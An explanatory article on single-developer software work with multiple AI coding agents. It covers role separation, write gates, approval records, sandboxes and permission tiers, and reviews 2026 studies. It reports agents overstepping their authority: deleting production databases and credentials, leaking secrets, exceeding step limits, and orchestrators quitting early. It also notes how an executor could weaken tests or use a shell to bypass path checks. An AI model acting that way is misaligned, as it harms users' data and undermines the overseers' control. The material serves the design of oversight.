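# Software development with one accountable person and several AI agents: roles, write gates and decision logs

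## One accountable person and several AI agents: the basic arrangement

Some software now comes from one person working with several AI agents. The person decides what to change and is accountable for the results, while the agents plan the change, look for faults in the plan and edit the code. Software teams have long divided work this way, and several of their safeguards depend on the division, but here one person is accountable for every role. Most direct evidence on how well this works dates from 2026 and comes from small teams that studied their own workflows.

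An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as those that read files or run commands, and using each result to choose the next step. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software called the harness must run the tool calls, return the results and refuse any call the agent has no permission to make. Some writers use "harness" more broadly. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) uses it for everything in an agent except the model, while Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses it for the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agents. The narrow meaning is more useful for describing who may change what.

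### A password-reset link, from request to record

For example, a web service emails a password reset link that works for 24 hours. The accountable person, the human who has authority to accept or reject a change and who answers for it, wants the link to expire after 1 hour so that a thief who gets into an old mailbox finds fewer working links. The code is in auth/reset.py and its tests are in tests/test_reset.py.

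The person types the request. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a plain program, starts the other agents and passes work between them. It first starts the designer, which reads the code and writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks without changing the product. The plan is to change one duration and add a test that a link fails after 61 minutes. It comes with a scope declaration, which lists the files the task may change. Here, those are only the two files above.

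Next the auditor reads the plan and reports defects for others to fix. A good auditor would ask whether a link emailed three hours before the change goes live stops working at that moment or stays valid for its full 24 hours. The plan doesn't specify this, so it goes back to the designer, and the revised version makes old links stop working as soon as the change goes live.

The person reads the revised plan and approves it. The harness stores an approval record of who approved what and under which rules. The file can change after approval, so the record includes a digest of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes.

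The executor, the only agent allowed to write, waits until this point to edit the two files. A write gate checks each edit and refuses it unless a valid approval covers exactly that change. If the executor also tried to tidy up auth/login.py, the gate would stop it. The process leaves a decision log for human readers and receipts for programs. The log holds the request, the question about old links, the answer, the reason for it and the option the person turned down. Each receipt lets a program check that a particular edit took place under a particular approval. The harness adds the receipts to a ledger, a file or database in which nobody edits old records.

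Morris, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts ways of working with agents by the human's role. People "outside the loop" state what they want and leave the building to agents. People "in the loop" inspect the code line by line and become a bottleneck, since agents generate code faster than anyone can read it. Morris prefers people to be "on the loop", where they improve the harness that shapes the agents' output. The password-reset arrangement falls between "in the loop" and "on the loop", because the person does not read every line as it appears, but nothing reaches the product without a human decision.

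### Repositories, branches and credentials

The change also has to go through the tools that programmers already use. GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, compares a repository to a project's folder. It holds all the project's files and each file's revision history. The executor works on a branch, a parallel version of the repository where edits do not affect the main one. It saves its edits as a commit, a recorded change with an author, a time and a 40-character ID that is a kind of digest. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch's changes into the main version. Reviewers look at the diff, which shows what the change adds and removes, and either approve it or ask for something different.

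Branch protection makes that review compulsory. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can block a merge until a set number of reviewers with write permission have approved it. An optional setting dismisses an approval if the diff changes afterwards, so new code can't be merged on an old approval. Another requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes to approve them. By default, these rules don't apply to administrators, which in a one-person project means the accountable person and any agent using that person's login.

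A program usually logs in with a credential such as an access token, a string that stands in for a password. Any person or program holding the token can use the rights attached to it. On GitHub, an application can act on behalf of a user, in which case GitHub shows the action as the user's own, performed through the application. It can also act as a bot with its own identity. This choice determines whether the history of auth/reset.py shows a person's name or an agent's.

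*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where nobody can trace an agent at fault back to someone accountable. This can happen because several people share one service account, because an agent serves several people and the logs omit whose task it was doing, or because the identity system never linked the agent to an owner. To prevent it, the framework gives each agent a lasting ID tied to a named owner and bans agents from using shared credentials or the owner's own. A lone developer who starts four agents from one terminal with one token breaks that ban, and any of the four could file an approval in the developer's name.

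### Separation of duties

Many of these safeguards come from a rule much older than AI agents, that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it as control AC-5 in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The control requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need different people, then set access rights to match. NIST gives the example of barring staff who administer access control from also administering audit functions.

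The stated purpose of separation of duties is to address abuse of authorised privileges and to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". A dishonest clerk who needs a colleague's signature on a false invoice has to persuade that colleague, who has a job to lose and their own judgment. Fraud is still possible under the rule, but it requires two people.

Computers can enforce separation of duties only through accounts. NIST points to the controls on account management and identity, including IA-2, which requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and tie that identity to the processes acting for the user. A system therefore treats two accounts as two people. People have always been able to defeat this by sharing a password or keeping a second account, but that took some effort and was plainly cheating. A developer working with agents can easily and legitimately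 give the designer, the auditor and the executor an account each, and the software will treat them as three parties.

Under a literal reading of IA-2, the three agents count as one party, because all of them are processes acting on behalf of one user. NIST's discussion of AC-5 describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", so it seems fair to treat a designer and an auditor as different roles. Separating the roles does not bring back the need for collusion, though, because one instruction from the person, or one misleading file, can reach all three agents.

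Much of the benefit of separate agents falls under the neighbouring control, AC-6 (least privilege), which limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require. An auditor agent with no write access cannot damage auth/reset.py, however badly it misreads the plan and whoever directs it.

NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI, including systems of several agents. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". When NIST updated the page on October 20, 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI had even a draft outline. NIST has yet to publish detailed guidance on AC-5 for a team of agents.

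### Doing the work and accepting the risk

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to their changes to certify that they have the right to submit the code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add that line, even to a patch they wrote entirely, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

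*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) turns this division into a general definition. A Responsibility Anchor is a natural person, or an institutional role traceable in the same way, with "formal authority to accept or reject residual risk" for a software baseline or an important part of one. The baseline is the version that the organisation treats as official, and residual risk is whatever can still go wrong after all the checks. With the reset link, for example, some people will open the email the next morning and find that the link has expired, and a slow mail server will occasionally use up most of the hour. Tests can't remove these problems, so somebody has to decide whether to accept them. In Wang and Liu's scheme, agents can produce candidate changes and evidence about them, but they never make that decision.

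The scheme keeps two judgments apart. A change is eligible if it avoids six kinds of failure: undecided intent, work beyond the agent's authority, an untraceable origin, thin evidence, poor preparation for release or recovery, and the lack of a valid person or role to answer for it. It is accepted only if it is eligible and the anchor also takes on the remaining risk. For a project with one final anchor R and a change x:

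Accepted(x) ⇔ Eligible(x) and Accept(R, x)

The designer's first plan for the reset link would have failed on intent because it didn't say what would happen to old links. A test suite that tried only new links would fail on evidence. Once both are fixed, the change is eligible, but it can wait indefinitely for the accountable person to accept it. That person can't make a poorly tested change eligible by wanting to ship it.

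Merging a change is different from accepting its business risk. A repository administrator may be able to merge code without the authority to accept that risk, and a compliance officer may have the authority but no login. Wang and Liu would therefore look at the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do. They hold that if these conflict, the change cannot be validly accepted until someone settles the conflict.

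Wang and Liu call an organisation with one final anchor "single-center". In such an organisation, one anchor has final authority to accept or reject the risk and can also override everyone else's authority over the software without changing the rules. The definition does not depend on headcount. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty keeps the same structure, while two engineers who each hold a veto that the other cannot remove have a different one. Wang and Liu stress that this is theory and leave empirical testing to later work, but it exactly describes the arrangement in the password-reset example.

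### One person behind every agent

The arrangement is weak if the accountable person can override every other participant, because the auditor's objection to the plan is then only advice. The person can take it, ignore it, or, perhaps without quite noticing, reword the auditor's instructions until the objection goes away.

Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can write a pull request when a user asks for one. If the repository requires approvals, that user's approval does not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve. The rule sensibly applies separation of duties by treating the person who requested the work as its author. Someone working alone has no other reviewer. They can use their administrator's exemption or drop the requirement, but either choice removes the control.

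Since September 1, 2026, an approval from Copilot can also count toward the number a pull request requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. New commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a human's, and administrators can choose which file paths it may approve. A cautious administrator would presumably exclude auth/. But in a one-person project, the administrator who picks the second reviewer is also the person under review, and the announcement includes no rule for pull requests that Copilot itself wrote.

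The checks can also fail because the agents make the same mistake, even if they don't obey the person too readily. Wang and Liu warn that coding, testing and reviewing agents with the same base model, specification and context may all miss the same defect. If neither the designer nor the auditor had thought about old links, the executor would have built what the plan described, tests based on the plan would have passed, and all three agents would have given the person a clean report. Their agreement would have been very weak evidence that the work was correct, because all three relied on the same incomplete plan.

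To make the evidence less uniform, Wang and Liu suggest deterministic code analysis, tests that the coding agent cannot see, models from different families, and review by outside experts. They add that different models can still share training data and specifications, so using a second vendor's model is only a partial fix. They also distinguish four kinds of independence: of model or method, of context, of criterion and of responsibility. A person working alone can get a fair amount of the first three, for example by using an auditor agent that never sees the designer's reasoning. Adding agents cannot provide independence of responsibility, which requires a second person whose refusal the first cannot override. Wang and Liu see no way around this requirement where a regulator demands separation of duties. Elsewhere, it is unclear how much the agents' checks on one another are worth without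 such a person, and the answer may well differ between a reset link and a payment system.

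## How design, audit and execution are divided among agents

The designer, the auditor and the executor can all be the same model. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a way of working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in the surviving transcripts Claude Opus 5 filled nearly every role. A session's role depends on the text it starts with, the tools it has and the point at which it must stop, so dividing the work mostly means writing those things down exactly.

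### What each role gets and gives back

The table follows Abdo and Brom's design with one change. Their main agent writes the design documents and later directs the executors, but the table splits those jobs between a designer and an orchestrator.

| Role | Receives | Produces | May read | May write | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The person's request, and answers to its questions | Decision record, specification, plan, tasks | The whole repository and past decisions | Its own documents, never the product | The person approves the document, or a question comes up that only the person can answer |
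| Auditor | The path of one document and the name of its stage | A list of defects with severities, or "no defect found" | That document, its template, the document it came from, past decisions | Nothing | It has checked the document against its list |
| Executor | One task, including its scope declaration | The edited files, a test result, notes on faults it saw and left alone | The files the task needs | Only the files in the scope declaration | The task's check passes, or it is in doubt |
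| Orchestrator | The approved tasks and the other agents' reports | Instructions to the other agents, and a log of the run | Everything the other agents produce | The log | Every task is done, or a file outside the scope has changed |

The auditor doesn't see the designer's account of how the work went, so it has to judge the document alone. When it audits tasks, the defects it looks for include decisions left to the executor and checks that nobody could run as written. Abdo and Brom also tell it that "no defect found" is a legitimate answer and the one they expect most of the time, presumably so that it doesn't invent faults.

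A new executor starts for each task and sees only that task and a fixed paragraph confining it to the listed files. If it notices a bug elsewhere, it makes a note of it without fixing it, so somebody has to read the notes afterwards. The auditor has read-only tools, but Abdo and Brom otherwise rely on the agents to obey these limits.

### Four documents between the request and the code

Agents in separate sessions don't share memory, so they pass work to each other as files. Abdo and Brom use four files, and the accountable person approves each one before the designer starts the next.

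The decision record holds one decision, the alternatives the person rejected, the consequences, and an observable sign that the decision should be reconsidered. For the reset link, the decision is a 1-hour limit, the rejected alternative is letting old links last their full 24 hours, and the sign might be a jump in support requests about expired links. The designer collects this information by asking the person one question per message.

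The specification states what must be true after the change, in terms a test can check. For example, a link must work 59 minutes after the service emails it and fail after 61, even if the service sent it before the change went live. "Links should expire promptly" would be too vague. The designer must also back each technical claim with a source it has opened. That matters here because the plan assumes the code calculates a link's age when somebody clicks it. If the code instead stored an expiry time with each link, shortening the duration would not affect links already sent, so the one-line change would not do what the person approved.

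The plan maps the change onto files, lists side effects and gives each step its own check. The email is one side effect to look into. If its text promised 24 hours, the scope declaration would need to list a third file. Here it mentions no time limit, so two files are enough.

Finally, the designer cuts the plan into tasks for an executor that has seen none of the above. The reset link needs only one:

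```
TASK 1 OF 1: shorten the life of password-reset links

Goal
  A reset link works for 1 hour after the service emails it.
  At present it works for 24 hours.

Files you may change
  auth/reset.py
  tests/test_reset.py

The plan changes `RESET_LINK_LIFETIME` in `auth/reset.py` from `timedelta(hours=24)` to `timedelta(hours=1)`. `link_is_valid()` already compares a link's age with this value, so older links follow the new limit too, with no exception. In `tests/test_reset.py`, the plan updates any test that expects 24 hours and adds two tests with a fixed clock to check that a link sent 59 minutes ago works and one sent 61 minutes ago fails.

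Check
  python -B -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider tests/test_reset.py
  Every test passes.

Stop and report, without working around the problem, if
  - RESET_LINK_LIFETIME is missing or another file overrides it
  - the change seems to need a third file
  - any instruction above has two possible meanings
If you notice an unrelated fault, write it down and leave it alone.
```

The sentence about exceptions is there because a helpful programmer might well add an exception for users with old links, and the person has already decided against that. The flags on the test command stop Python and its test runner from creating cache files, which would fall outside the scope declaration.

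Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, tested an agent that does only the designer's work. At a large industrial software organisation, it drafted architecture documents from a shared repository. It could propose text but not commit to the main branch, and a human had to approve every draft. Their rules include marking gaps instead of filling them with something plausible. Under that rule, the first plan for the reset link would have marked the treatment of old links as missing.

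Klatt and colleagues had the agent regenerate 13 documents that people had written. The new versions scored a median of 19 points higher on a quality rubric, and their scores varied much less. But the agent had better templates and richer background material than the original writers, so it doesn't account for all of the gain. The rubric also doesn't measure whether a design is sound. Eleven of the 13 practitioners who tried the workflow rejected agent output that no human had reviewed.

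### Dividing by stage or by subject

Squad, an open-source project built on GitHub Copilot, divides work among its agents by specialty rather than by stage of development. GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* (2026) describes a starting team of a lead, a frontend developer, a backend developer and a tester. According to Squad's *Your Team*, the software scans a repository and proposes three to seven suitable team members, whom the person can accept, change or remove.

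Each agent has a role file called a charter. The template in Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* covers the agent's expertise, the areas it owns, the work it handles and the work it leaves to others. An agent that is unsure must say so and suggest who might know. When Squad's coordinator starts an agent, it pastes in the charter, lists the input files and adds the person's message. The agent also reads a shared file of team decisions before it begins. Squad's developers use a team of 21 agents, with separate roles including security, accessibility and releases.

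A routing table then matches file patterns to owners. One rule might send everything in auth/ to the backend developer and another might send tests to the tester. The reset-link change would then go to two agents, and somebody would have to check that both counted the hour from the same moment. Splitting by subject makes more sense for a change that spans a database, an API and a web page than for one that touches two files.

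Squad's lead sets the architecture and reviews all submissions, so the same agent handles design and audit. One useful check is that when a reviewer rejects a change, the agent that wrote it can't revise it, and the coordinator has to hand the work to another agent or to the person. The person can override any decision.

A charter alone doesn't keep an agent in its role. Microsoft acknowledges that role drift isn't solved, and gives the example of an agent that takes an instruction to fix a test as a reason to redesign authentication. Squad therefore adds several more layers of control, including guards on file writes, automated tests and human review.

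### The orchestrator's discretion

Descriptions of this arrangement often leave out the orchestrator, which decides what text each of the other agents sees and when the work is finished. An agent in that role often has more freedom than the designer, the auditor or the executor, and few of its decisions show up in the diff.

Squad has four response modes, ranging from an immediate answer by the coordinator to several agents working in parallel. Its guide lets the coordinator choose the mode. In the "lightweight" mode, meant for small fixes, an agent starts without its charter or the team's decisions. Changing 24 hours to 1 looks like a small fix, but an agent working in this mode could miss both its own boundaries and the recorded decision about old links without anyone breaking a rule.

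The coordinator can also fail to delegate. When its instructions had grown past 2,000 lines, it sometimes did the specialists' work itself. To fix this, the developers put one rule at the top and bottom of the prompt: "You are a DISPATCHER, not a DOER."

Similar problems occur in experiments. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested lead agents that could keep working while their helpers did. With only minimal instructions, these leads often acted on partial results or ended the task before the helpers had finished, and they scored about 6 points lower than leads that had to wait. Explicitly instructing them to collect every report before proceeding closed the gap. Abdo and Brom's orchestrator also usually chose to continue when it had to judge whether a rule applied.

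One remedy is to make the orchestrator an ordinary program. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe et al., 2026) describes CodeScribe, a program that alternates an author agent and a reviewer agent for at most five cycles. It caps the number of steps and rejects tool calls that break the rules. When the same loop ran under Claude Code with the limits stated only in the prompt, agents often exceeded them. One took 67 steps against a limit of 30, while no CodeScribe agent exceeded its limit.

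A program also has drawbacks. CodeScribe's agents lost steps each time it rejected a command, and a fixed loop can't adapt to a job that doesn't fit it. The program's rules also need careful design, because the loop ends without a final review if the author agent reports that the work is complete. A program is enough for the reset link, which has one task and a fixed order of events.

### One engineer and four agents at Itaú Unibanco

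*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025 a single engineer built a digital-signature service for people without an account, on top of the bank's existing systems. The bank had scoped the work for four people over six three-week sprints.

The engineer worked with agents in four roles. One gathered requirements, and another wrote specifications with all nine of the project's repositories as context. The other two wrote code, divided by how much judgment it needed. GitHub Copilot wrote the business rules and user-facing logic, and the engineer reviewed each piece. Devin, another coding agent, wrote routine infrastructure and integrations on its own. The specification template listed the files the agent should expect to change, the tests that determined when the job was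 finished and the actions the agent was not allowed to take.

None of the four was an auditor. Automated checks blocked any feature with less than 90% test coverage or a failing test, and the engineer reviewed the code. Although the "one-person squad" had one developer, other people did the final validation, including an accessibility specialist who signed off each feature.

The engineer delivered all five features in three sprints, half the planned time. At first review, 90% of the generated code passed without structural changes. Validation found one defect, an accessibility bug, and none turned up after release. Direct staffing cost R$60,000 against an original R$492,000.

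The engineer was also one of the paper's authors, and the 90% figure ignores small changes to formatting and names. All 113 integration tests passed, but passing was a condition for releasing a feature. The time was halved relative to the project's plan. At the team's historical pace of four or five features in four sprints, five features would have taken four or five sprints, and against that pace the saving is between 25% and 40%.

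The effort figures are less reliable. The paper reports a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per complexity point as a 51% reduction, but that would be 75%. Elsewhere, it gives 2.2 as the number of points completed per hour. It is safer to leave that comparison out.

In a single self-reported case, one engineer shipped a working service this way inside a regulated bank, which shows that it is possible. The case can't show how much of the result came from the agents, because there was no comparison group and the engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank. Vilas Boas and colleagues credit much of the speed to eliminating meetings and handoffs, which would help any very small team. They also say that rework came most often from undocumented behaviour in older systems, the same kind of omission as the old reset links. For lasting use, they would prefer two engineers and a part-time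 product strategist, since a project with one engineer stalls if that person leaves, but they haven't tested that arrangement.

### When extra roles pay

In 2026 several groups compared smaller and larger sets of agents on the same work. Dhruv and colleagues tested two workflows for translating parts of a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. One used an author agent and a reviewer agent. The larger workflow had one agent choosing files, several translating them in parallel and one merging the results. Humans wrote the specification and the plan, and only humans could record approvals. All 14 runs started from the same code and the same 445 candidate files. To check a translated file, a script first altered it to confirm that a benchmark detected the change, then tested whether the unaltered version reproduced the original program's numbers.

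With Opus 5 in every role, the parallel workflow finished 15 files at $2.91 each, while CodeScribe's author and reviewer finished 12 to 15 files per run at about $1 each. That comparison changes both the harness and the number of agents. A cleaner comparison runs both setups in Claude Code with Opus 5. The author and reviewer pair translated the same 15 files for $17.76, against $43.68 for the parallel workflow, and both took 69 minutes. A repeat of the pair's run, started without the notes that earlier runs had left in Claude Code's memory, cost $1.88 per file, so the saving isn't always that large. CodeScribe did worse with the cheaper Sonnet 5, finishing only three files per run at about $2 each.

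Dhruv and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the agents had to read. Each file was small compared with the background material an agent had to read before working on it, and every parallel agent read that material separately. The same applies to the reset link, where an agent may read thousands of lines of login code to change one number, and each extra agent reads much of it again.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could start helpers. Both built whole programs, which should suit a team better because there is more work to divide. On 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two identical runs on one task differed by about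 7 points on average, so one good run is not enough to judge a team.

On 16 hard tasks, the helpers added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 2.8 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the older model's gain seems to have come from checking. When Lyu and colleagues told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent, in a few sentences, to test the original program's behaviour before writing code, it gained 6.7 points and cost about 50% more, whereas helpers cost 275% more. They also found that a new session with an empty memory made faster early progress on existing code than a long, continuing session. A separate auditor provides both extra checking and a fresh session, so these results support using one auditor more than they support using five executors.

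Samway and colleagues report more favorable results for teams, though they also found them expensive, at three to seven times the cost of a solo agent. On the same benchmark of rebuilding programs, extra agents were most useful for planning. A lead agent that delegated only planning matched one that delegated planning, coding and checking, at half the cost. Cheap models worked well as planners but badly as coders, and using more than four coders or checkers added little. On another benchmark, where the repository already dictated the plan, extra agents were most useful for coding. These results fit a common-sense rule that extra agents help where the work is stuck. Work on the reset link was stuck on an unanswered question about old links.

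Lyu and colleagues found the largest gains on hard tasks, while Samway and colleagues found them on easy ones. The two studies used different harnesses and let the models reason for different amounts, and either could explain the disagreement. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends three to five agents and says that three focused agents consistently beat one working three times as long. He gives no measurements to support this, and the equal-cost results of Lyu and colleagues are evidence against it.

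These experiments all measure correct output, not the damage prevented by restricting each agent's access. For a change to login code, one independent audit seems worthwhile even if it rarely finds anything, while parallel executors seem wasteful.

Anyone unsure whether a team of agents would suit their project can test it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends replaying the same tasks through the current single agent and the proposed team, and adopting the team only if it meets both the required success rate and the cost limit. It advises checking that the extra agents actually ran before comparing results, because some systems labelled multi-agent effectively operate as a single agent.

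## Giving one agent the only right to write

Only the executor may edit auth/reset.py. Each task gets a new executor, so only one session at a time has the right to write.

One reason for the rule is that parallel writers make conflicting choices. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents that each build half of a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. Even if both see the whole request, the background and the bird may have different styles because neither agent can see the other's work. Yan, who works at Cognition, the company that makes Devin, sums this up as "Actions carry implicit decisions". Nobody has said whether the reset link still works at exactly 60 minutes, so with two executors, one could write code that accepts the link at that point while the other writes a test that expects it to fail.

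A single writer also makes changes easier to trace. If auth/login.py changes during a task that doesn't cover it, either the executor went beyond its scope or something outside the process wrote to the folder. If five agents can write to the folder, the file alone doesn't show which one changed it. Checking is also simpler because every edit to the product goes through the executor.

### Working files, the shared branch and production

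The rule can apply to the working files (the executor's own copy of the repository), the shared branch (from which all later work starts) or production (the running service with its users and data). Mistakes do more harm in that order. If the executor sets the link's lifetime to 1 minute in its working files, the person can throw the copy away. If the mistake reaches the shared branch, the next task starts from faulty code. If it reaches production, customers can't get back into their accounts.

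Letting only one agent write to the working files is little help if that agent can also access production systems. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents in which a single agent with too much access destroyed data. In 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026 an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, erased the PocketOS production database and the backup on the same storage volume.

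In the password-reset example, the executor can write only working files. A program merges the change after the person approves it, and deploying it to production takes another decision. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework with the same split, in which ordinary code rather than an agent deploys the software after a human approves. Some teams give agents more control over the shared branch. One team at OpenAI has agents do almost all pull request reviews, and human review is optional.

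### Tool lists, paths and sandboxes

The simplest restriction is a list of the tools each agent may call. Osmani recommends a reviewer agent that can only run tests, a style checker and a security scan. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, extends the idea to five permission tiers. The last column below shows how the tiers apply to the reset link. A shell is a tool that can run any command on the machine.

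| Tier | Meant for | May write | Shell | In the reset-link example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploration and review | Nothing | No | Auditor |
| Scribe | Documents and other limited writing | Declared paths only | No | Designer |
| Operations | Git, automated builds, deployment | Yes | Yes | A program, after the person approves |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes | Executor |
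| Orchestrator | Coordinating the other agents | Anything | Yes | Nobody |

Unrestricted tools seem a poor choice for the orchestrator, which only has to start other agents and write a log.

Madatha's software checks these tiers when it installs an agent's definition, so an auditor whose definition includes shell access is never installed. After installation, enforcement depends on the harness. According to Madatha, as of June 2026 Claude Code rejected calls to tools outside an agent's list, Cursor could run a check before each shell command, and several others, including OpenAI's Codex, did little or nothing to enforce an agent's declared permissions.

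The next restriction is on paths. A harness can compare each write with the scope declaration. Adapted from Madatha's version, the check for the reset link looks like this:

```
allowed = {"auth/reset.py", "tests/test_reset.py"}

check_write(role, path):
    if role is not "executor":            refuse
    p = the real location of path, relative to the project folder
    if p is outside the project folder:   refuse
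    if p is not in allowed:               refuse
    otherwise:                            allow
```

Finding the real location matters because one file can have many names. The path auth/../auth/login.py leads to auth/login.py, which isn't on the list. A symbolic link, a file entry that points to another file, could also disguise the target. Madatha's version accepts any path that begins with a permitted prefix, which works for folders. For single files the match should be exact, since auth/reset.py.bak also begins with auth/reset.py.

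Madatha applies the path check only to the scribe tier, which has no shell. An executor with a shell could overwrite auth/login.py with one command, without calling the tool that the check guards. The person could take the shell away and have the harness run the tests, but the executor wrote tests/test_reset.py, and when that program runs, it can write wherever the account running it can. The path check therefore stops a careless executor but not every write.

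A separate working copy limits the damage from stray edits. Git can create a worktree, which is an extra folder with its own checkout of the same repository. Osmani describes several tools that give each agent its own worktree. The person can keep working in another folder and delete the agent's copy if the task goes wrong.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) points out that worktrees don't make two changes compatible. Suppose one executor makes the reset link expire sooner while another, in its own worktree, adds a sentence to the email saying the link works for 24 hours. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. Each change passes its own tests, but customers get an email that gives the wrong expiry time.

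An agent in a worktree on the developer's machine can also reach the developer's logins. Only one role should therefore hold the token that can merge, in this example the program that acts on the person's approval. If the executor has no such token, GitHub rejects any merge it attempts. Access to production passwords should be restricted in the same way. In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up by Qu's group, one scenario asked agents only to move an old database to a new layout, and all four pairings of agent and model in that example leaked production credentials.

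An operating-system sandbox can block writes outside the permitted locations, including those made through shells and test code. It applies the same limits to the agent and to any program the agent starts. For the reset link, it could allow writes to the two files and a temporary folder.

Nikolaev adds a broker, a trusted program that checks each edit and then makes it on the agent's behalf. The broker grants a lease, a temporary right to write, to one agent at a time, and each new lease has a higher number than the last. If an executor hangs and the orchestrator starts a replacement, the broker rejects any edits the old executor later tries to save, because its lease number is outdated. The strict version needs Linux, because the isolation is weaker on macOS. An agent can bypass the broker if the coding tool doesn't let the broker intercept writes.

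### Persuasion, structure and controls the agent cannot edit

Hartman sorts frameworks for coding agents by what the agent can ignore. Some rely on persuasion, giving the model instructions it may or may not follow. Some rely on structure fixed in advance, putting effort into an approved specification and plan and then largely trusting the agent to build what they describe. Others rely on controls, which are code that runs around the agent and that it cannot edit.

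A scope declaration that names two files can serve as persuasion, structure or control, depending on where it appears. In the executor's prompt, it is persuasion. In a task file that the auditor has checked and the person has approved, it is part of a structure fixed in advance, though the executor can still stray from it. In a path check or sandbox, it is a control, as long as the executor can't edit the check.

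Hartman built Consort around controls of this kind. An ordinary program determines which step comes next, and work waits at each gate until a human approves it. The tests stay locked while the agent writes the code. Whatever the agent reports, the code passes only if the tests succeed in the test runner against a temporary branch of a real database.

In the password-reset example, the executor may edit both the code and its test, so it could make a failing test pass by weakening the test. Consort gives the tests to one agent and the code to another. The harness could split the reset-link work the same way and still have only one writer at a time. It could let one session write the 61-minute test, take tests/test_reset.py off the allowed list, and only then let another session change the duration.

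Hartman's argument that the guarantees hold however the agent behaves is true only if nothing can bypass the controls, as a shell can bypass a path check. Hartman hasn't yet shown that Consort produces better code, and presents that as a hypothesis for a planned experiment. The comparison with other frameworks also dates quickly. While Hartman was revising the paper, the rival framework BMAD gained an orchestrator written as code and gates that only humans can waive.

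Few public projects declare limits for their agents. Madatha collected 10,008 GitHub repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI agents. Only 31 of these files, about 0.5%, declared permissions, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha calls the result indicative, because agent tools have no standard way to write permissions and the search program could have missed some declarations. Developers may also have set limits outside the repository, which this count would miss. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these projects rely on persuading the agent or on the harness's defaults.

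### What a written scope does

Persuasion can make a measurable difference. Qu and colleagues study "overeager" actions, in which an agent does what the user asked and also something the user never authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk and .env.old, the only copy of a set of production credentials. An overeager agent deletes the credentials along with the junk.

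The pilot had 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, went out of scope in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

The 17.1-point gap is probably near the top of the range. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand, and the effect shrank to 2.6 points in a broader set that also varied the wording, the folder's contents and other features. The pilot was also noisy, and MiniMax's result fell from 21.1% to 6.6% with a different random seed.

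They also warn that an agent given the block may simply match its actions to the text without working out what the user would allow. This is a problem for a benchmark, but for someone writing a task it is a reason to list the files, since the executor only has to match its actions to the list.

In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. This caution did not appear to reduce task completion, since OpenHands finished 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The overreach rates may be somewhat high, because people who rechecked 50 runs agreed with about three-quarters of the automatic judge's findings of overreach. *SNARE* reports overreach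 in about one in five harmless tasks, but it searched for scenarios that provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

### Nine features under written rules

Abdo and Brom's workflow mostly relies on the agents to obey their instructions. Their study was closer to everyday use and covered all nine features, in seven projects, that they had run with the final version of the workflow in September and October 2026. Some were programs, such as a numerical solver, but five delivered books, a research dossier or a research paper. The agents finished 288 of the 581 planned tasks, and five of the nine features were complete.

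Before each round of work, the orchestrator recorded the path, size and modification time of every file in the deliverable's folder. After each block of tasks, it listed the files again and compared the two lists. If a file that no task had yet declared had changed, the round was supposed to stop. The orchestrator flagged 11 of the 247 checks in the logs, and four of those stopped the work.

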